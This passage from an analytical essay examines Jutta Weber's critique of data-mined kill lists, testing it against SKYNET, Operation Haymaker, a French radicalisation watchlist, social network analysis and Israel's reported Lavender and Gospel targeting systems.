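SKYNET shows how human and machine decisions could become entwined and hard to trace, as Weber describes. Analysts supplied the seven courier phones and the features that the software used to rank phones. The ranking seemed credible because it matched people analysts already suspected. If a later official had treated Zaidan's score as new evidence, they would have counted an old suspicion twice. According to Just Security's article, responsibility also becomes harder to assign when several agencies contribute to a decision and no single person pulls the trigger.

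Decisions that entwine people and software can sometimes be traced, though. An agency can keep the training data, run the software again and see which features raised a score, which it cannot do with an analyst's hunch. Secrecy prevents outsiders from doing any of this. Bilal Abdul Kareem, a New Yorker, sued the government in what his lawyer called an "assassination case". According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, the government invoked the state secrets privilege, and the judge dismissed the case. The government could have used the same privilege to keep a decision made entirely on paper out of court.

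Gerwitz warns that blaming the algorithm makes the killing of innocent people look like a technical fault that better software could fix. The same argument came up again after US forces struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed at least 175 people, most of them young girls. Much of the coverage concerned what part the chatbot Claude had played. In *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, Baker (2026) argues that chatbots had nothing to do with the targeting and that human choices over many years led to the strike. Weber's claim avoids the mistake of blaming the algorithm only if it covers the people involved as well as the software.

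### Hitting a target and choosing one

John Brennan, who led the panel that reviewed names for Obama, made the official case for precision in 2012, saying that drones could strike a military objective exactly while limiting harm to others. He added that one could argue no earlier weapon had done more to help distinguish al-Qaeda terrorists from civilians. The leaked documents partly support this. Jurecic notes that in Somalia and Yemen, drone operators often held fire because they could not make or keep a positive identification. Officials took 79 days on average to approve a target, which suggests that they did not rush the decision.

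Suchman replies that claims like Brennan's confuse two kinds of accuracy, whether a weapon hits what its operators aim at and whether they are right to aim there. If analysts mistake a reporter for a courier, a perfectly guided missile will kill the reporter. This distinction supports Weber's argument, which concerns how people become targets before anyone fires. Suchman published it four years after Weber's article, but Weber had already questioned talk of precision. In a journal editorial, Krasmann and Weber (2015) wrote that the presumed precision of drones had become an argument for bombing cities.

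The leaked files on Operation Haymaker, a US campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, show how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. Over five months in 2012, US forces carried out 27 airstrikes and recorded 155 people as enemies killed. The strikes hit only 19 intended targets. The military's table gives the strikes a 70% success rate (19 divided by 27), although nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets. In the same months, 27 ground raids captured 61 people, 13 of them intended targets, and killed two.

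Jurecic objects that someone who was not the intended target was not necessarily a civilian. People travelling with a militant commander are often fighters, and the law may permit killing them. But The Intercept's source said that the military labelled dead men of fighting age as enemies unless evidence proved otherwise, so we cannot tell from its count how many were fighters. The source also said that every mission began as a search for one person. Although these strikes were aimed at particular people, most of the dead had been judged, if at all, by the people they were with, which is the same kind of judgement that signature strikes rely on.

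Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft. He partly blamed the camera's narrow view, which he compared to looking through a soda straw. His finding counts against Brennan's claim, but the problem he describes is what crews can see and how they work together, not data mining.

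People can also choose the wrong target without using a database. A business rival falsely told US forces that Haji Matin, a timber trader in Kunar, was a militant. US forces bombed his home, killed several of his relatives and took over one of his lumberyards as an outpost. Matin then became a formidable insurgent leader. The rival's lie had helped to create a real enemy, who in 2012 appeared in the diagram of contacts that accompanied the case against Munib.

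In 2010, US forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, after crews misread drone video. Gregory, whose study Suchman cites, describes a scattered network of people trying to make a "positive identification" of a threat to US troops nearby. The video made these distant viewers feel closer to the troops but not to the Afghans on the screen. Lauren Wilcox, whom Suchman also cites, doubts that sharper images would prevent such errors when viewers already feel that the people they are watching are dangerous.

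An account based only on data would leave out the main cause of the Uruzgan deaths. Weber's claim about entwined decisions can include the cameras and radio links the crews depended on, but her criticism of data mining does not explain why the crews saw a threat.

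## How scholars have used the article, and Weber's return to it

Weber's article was one of seven in the special issue on lists. The others covered subjects such as online gambling, private security firms and banking. In their introduction to the issue, *The Politics of the List*, de Goede, Leander and Sullivan (2016) point out that researchers usually study a list by asking who is behind it or what criteria they applied. The editors wanted to start with the list itself and ask what it allows people to do.

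### Lists that create what they record

The editors argue that lists help to create what they seem only to record. Whoever makes a list decides what counts as an entry and where the list stops, and the entries then look as if they had always belonged together.

They cite Weber when they say that digital form changes a list's "reach, form and combinability". Officials can search an electronic list, copy it to another agency or merge it with other files, all of which is slow on paper. Another article in the issue, by Anthony Amicelle and Elida Jakobsen, describes how banks used sanctions lists differently once the lists became electronic. It supports this part of Weber's argument with evidence from banking, where less is secret than in drone warfare.

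The editors also cite her on how hard it is to challenge a listing. They write that people on kill lists face a logic that is "difficult to contest, escape and control". They attribute this partly to the neutral look of a list, which hides the choices behind it. A simpler obstacle is that the government does not tell people they are on a kill list.

The journal covers geography, and the editors also use the disposition matrix to make a geographical point. The matrix lists people, organisations and practices rather than places, so an entry could follow a suspect across borders.

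In their article for the issue, *The Politics of Security Lists* (2016), two of its editors, Marieke de Goede and Gavin Sullivan, argue that sanctions lists and similar security lists "materialise the categories they purport to describe". Their main example, according to the introduction, is the UN's list of people and groups associated with al-Qaeda. By putting scattered local groups under one heading, the list helped make al-Qaeda a single worldwide organisation. It also turned speculative allegations into entries that looked objective.

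A committee can do all of this without data mining. If de Goede and Sullivan are right, part of what Weber attributes to databases is true of lists in general, and her own contribution is narrower. She explains how software could keep finding new people to put under a heading that officials have already created.

### Who cites the article, and for what

The fullest later use of the article is in law. Anwar and Klonowska (2025), in *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects*, compare SKYNET, the NSA's search for couriers in Pakistani phone records, with a French watchlist of people suspected of Islamist radicalisation. They cite Weber's article four times, twice quoting its judgement that the link between someone's pattern of life and suspicion of terrorism is arbitrary because no "transparent or consistent line of argument" justifies the criteria.

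The other two citations support the factual claims that governments keep kill lists and that data from national watchlists feed them. The second claim is uncertain because the officials who described the matrix did not name the FBI's watchlist as a source. Citing Weber adds no evidence for it, though a reader who finds the claim in two articles may think it does.

The French case is more useful as a test, because Anwar and Klonowska gathered material on it that does not come from Weber. The list had more than 20,000 names in 2018. Some came from algorithms that search telephone data for links to suspects, and others from relatives, teachers and employers. The two scholars used public statements to compile 13 signs that officials treated as suspicious, including growing a beard, resenting dogs and suddenly sleeping on the floor. Since 2019, officials have also been able to match the list against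 records of psychiatric patients, which fits Weber's account of how merged data produce new grounds for suspicion. Signs such as beards and a dislike of dogs fit it less well, because they look like ordinary stereotypes that people could have come up with without a computer.

By 2020 the French authorities were actively monitoring only about 8,000 of the roughly 22,000 people still on the list. Officials keep a person's data for five years after closing the file, so a list like this can stay long even while the number of people under active suspicion falls.

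Anwar and Klonowska call SKYNET's output a kill list, which goes further than the leaked slides. They report that a US court found that the journalist Ahmad Zaidan could not "allege adequately a link between Skynet and the Kill List". They take this finding as a sign of how little the law can do for people on such lists. The finding is also a reason for caution about using that term for SKYNET's output.

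In science and technology studies, Suchman and colleagues cite the article once, in passing, to support the statement that militaries rarely identify a target as a particular individual and more often rely on profiles and categories. Weber is one of the three authors, so the citation is not independent support. They do set a useful limit on her thesis, however, by saying that they do not start from the premise that violence produces its targets "de novo", or from nothing. They open with a US helicopter crew in Baghdad who mistook journalists' cameras for weapons in 2007, a case in which data mining played no part.

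Some works that could be mistaken for responses to the article do not discuss it. In security studies, *Toward a Critique of Algorithmic Violence* (Bellanova, Irion and colleagues, 2021) cites the text by Suchman, Follis and Weber but not Weber's own article. Fitzgerald's *Death by Data* (2025) argues, much as Weber does, that drone targeting relies more on possibility than on probability. Fitzgerald takes the idea from Louise Amoore, whom Weber also cites, and does not cite Weber. Suchman's *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025) also criticises targeting by correlation without discussing Weber's article. These works may resemble one another because their authors have read the same sources.

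None of these scholars disputes Weber's article at length, and none tests whether data mining makes kill lists grow. Kristina Irion comes closest to an objection in her exchange with Bellanova and colleagues, though she does not direct it at Weber. She writes that often "it is not the algorithm that is violent but the actors and processes". She worries that if scholars call nearly every use of data violent, they will have no non-violent alternative to recommend. Rune Saugmann, a co-author, replies that a broad idea of violence can expose harms that older definitions miss.

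Irion's worry applies to Weber. If error and growth are inherent in the logic of data mining, it is hard to see what a better search would look like, or why SKYNET's third method should count as an improvement on its first, even though it raised far fewer false alarms.

### From databases to social networks

Weber next wrote a chapter with Katja Mayer on social network analysis, which represents people as points joined by links, such as phone calls, to find groups and central figures. Sociologists developed the method in the early twentieth century. According to Weber, it became important to the US military after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when critics accused officials of failing to "connect the dots". The Army and Marine Corps promoted it in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual, and its advocates credited it with helping to capture Saddam Hussein.

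In *Targeting from a Distance*, Mayer and Weber (2021) describe the method as "co-constituting the worlds it studies", meaning that it helps create the groups it is supposed to find. A diagram of phone calls can link a commander to his landlord with the same line that links him to his deputy. The landlord then has a place in the network, and he may look important if several other people rent from him.

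The chapter fills a gap in the argument about databases. A correlation between two people's movements is a weak reason to kill either of them, but network analysis can use it to assign them positions in an organisation, which is a stronger reason. Mayer and Weber add that the method supports a rhetoric of precision, because it is presented as a way to pick out "high value" targets.

Their subject is how US military texts describe and depict the method. Those texts are good evidence of what the military hoped for, but weaker evidence of what analysts did. The analysts in Lindsay's study, for example, drew network diagrams that algorithms could not use.

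### Why targeting software got less attention than autonomous weapons

In her 2024 article, Weber complains that scholars and diplomats long neglected military data science because they were focused on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. For about ten years, she writes, the debate was about the legal and ethical problems of such weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and China argued over how to define them, probably, Weber thinks, to avoid regulation. Others dismissed them as "Terminator" fantasies or something for the distant future. Meanwhile, software that helped people choose targets was already in use.

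Much of the debate focused on "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep real authority over the use of force. Targeting software can escape this demand because a person still takes part in the decision. If the rule only requires a human to approve each strike, an officer who approves a name after a few seconds has complied.

Weber adds that armies can present the software as an ethical tool. The Israeli military says that its targeting process checks whether targets comply with international law and that military lawyers then review them. Suchman, by contrast, sees the case for AI targeting in Gaza as having shifted from precision to speed. She quotes an Israeli military spokesman saying that the emphasis was on damage, not accuracy. Both may be right, since an army can stress destruction at the start of a war and legality once critics respond.

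The complaint about neglect is more justified against the diplomats than against the scholars. Weber's own article and the rest of the special issue had been out for eight years by then, and journalists had published the SKYNET slides even earlier.

Weber also places the software in a longer history. In Vietnam, US patrols collected information about villagers for the Hamlet Evaluation System, and IBM mainframes sorted it to predict insurgent activity. She writes, citing the anthropologist Roberto González, that the system also produced kill lists. She sees the same way of thinking continuing to the present. This makes post-relational databases seem less essential to her argument, since they did not exist in the 1960s. Weber responds that the basic methods are old, but the computing power and volume of data are new. Her argument then depends more on the amount of data than on the design of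 the database.

### Lavender and Gospel

Her main new case is Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023 and April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on two Israeli systems in +972 Magazine, relying largely on anonymous intelligence sources. One, called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other structures to bomb. According to Weber, it could produce as many targets in a day as human analysts had found in a year.

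Lavender marks people. Fitzgerald quotes Abraham's description of how it works:

1. Staff give the software data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The software learns which features these people have in common. One example, which Anwar and Klonowska take from the same reporting, is being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Another is changing phones every few months.
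3. It looks for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost every person a score from 1 to 100.
4. People with high scores become potential targets.

Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, about one resident in 62, and had a known error rate of about 10%. If this means that one in ten of the people marked was not a militant, about 3,700 were listed by mistake. The rate can hardly be the share of all civilians who were wrongly marked, because 10% of civilians would be more than 200,000 people. How the military decided what counted as an error is not public, and the 10% does not cover bystanders killed in the strikes.

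One source told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. Suchman explains that the check was mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the two groups have no women fighters. At 20 seconds each, one analyst working eight hours a day could get through all 37,000 names in 26 days.

The Israeli military denies the central claim. In the statement that Weber quotes, it says that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that its information systems are merely tools for analysts. Weber finds this hard to believe because the military had announced that it would work with Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies. This is a weak reason, because a contract with Palantir does not show what Lavender does.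 The testimony of people who say they used the system is better evidence, although outsiders cannot check it.

### How far the comparison holds

Weber introduces the comparison cautiously, writing that American and Israeli methods "seem" to have parallels and that reading Abraham's articles gave her a feeling of déjà vu. She says analysts "presumably" drew on social media, as she believes they did for the matrix. Later she is less cautious, stating that Lavender's errors come from its underlying logic and not from an early stage of development, and pointing to the matrix and the US watchlist as proof. But nobody has published an error rate for the matrix, and the 98% figure she cites for the watchlist concerns confused names.

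SKYNET is also a closer American parallel to Lavender than the matrix, which mainly held files on suspects and plans for dealing with them. Abraham's sources say that Lavender learned from known members of a group and then scored a whole population. SKYNET did the same with Pakistani phones. The two differ mainly in what followed. The SKYNET slides do not mention a strike, while the Israeli sources say that people marked by Lavender were bombed, often at home with their families.

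The testimony supports Weber's account of growth better than anything public about the matrix does. "The targets never end," one source said, adding that another 36,000 were always waiting. Yet the same sources described superiors shouting at them to "bring us more targets", and Fitzgerald notes that the bombing soon required more targets than were known. The military had also decided to treat low-ranking militants as targets. So the demand for names already existed, much as it did among the commandos in Lindsay's study, and the software made it possible to meet that demand.

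According to Abraham's sources, staff did not know how many civilians each strike had killed or, for low-ranking suspects, even whether the target was dead. This counts against Weber's view that such systems turn their errors into improvements, because software cannot learn from a mistake that nobody records. In her 2024 article, Weber calls the reasoning behind these systems abductive, meaning that it generates possible explanations for what someone has observed. She concedes in a footnote that abduction can be a constructive way to gain knowledge. A doctor uses it when a rash suggests measles, but also orders a test before treating the patient and afterwards finds out whether the treatment worked.

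Suchman, Fitzgerald, and Anwar and Klonowska all describe Lavender much as Weber does, but they rely largely on the same reporting, so their agreement does not make the testimony any stronger. Both sides accept that the military had a database and that analysts used it to find targets. They disagree about whether the software predicted who was a militant, and the comparison with data mining in the United States depends on whether it did.
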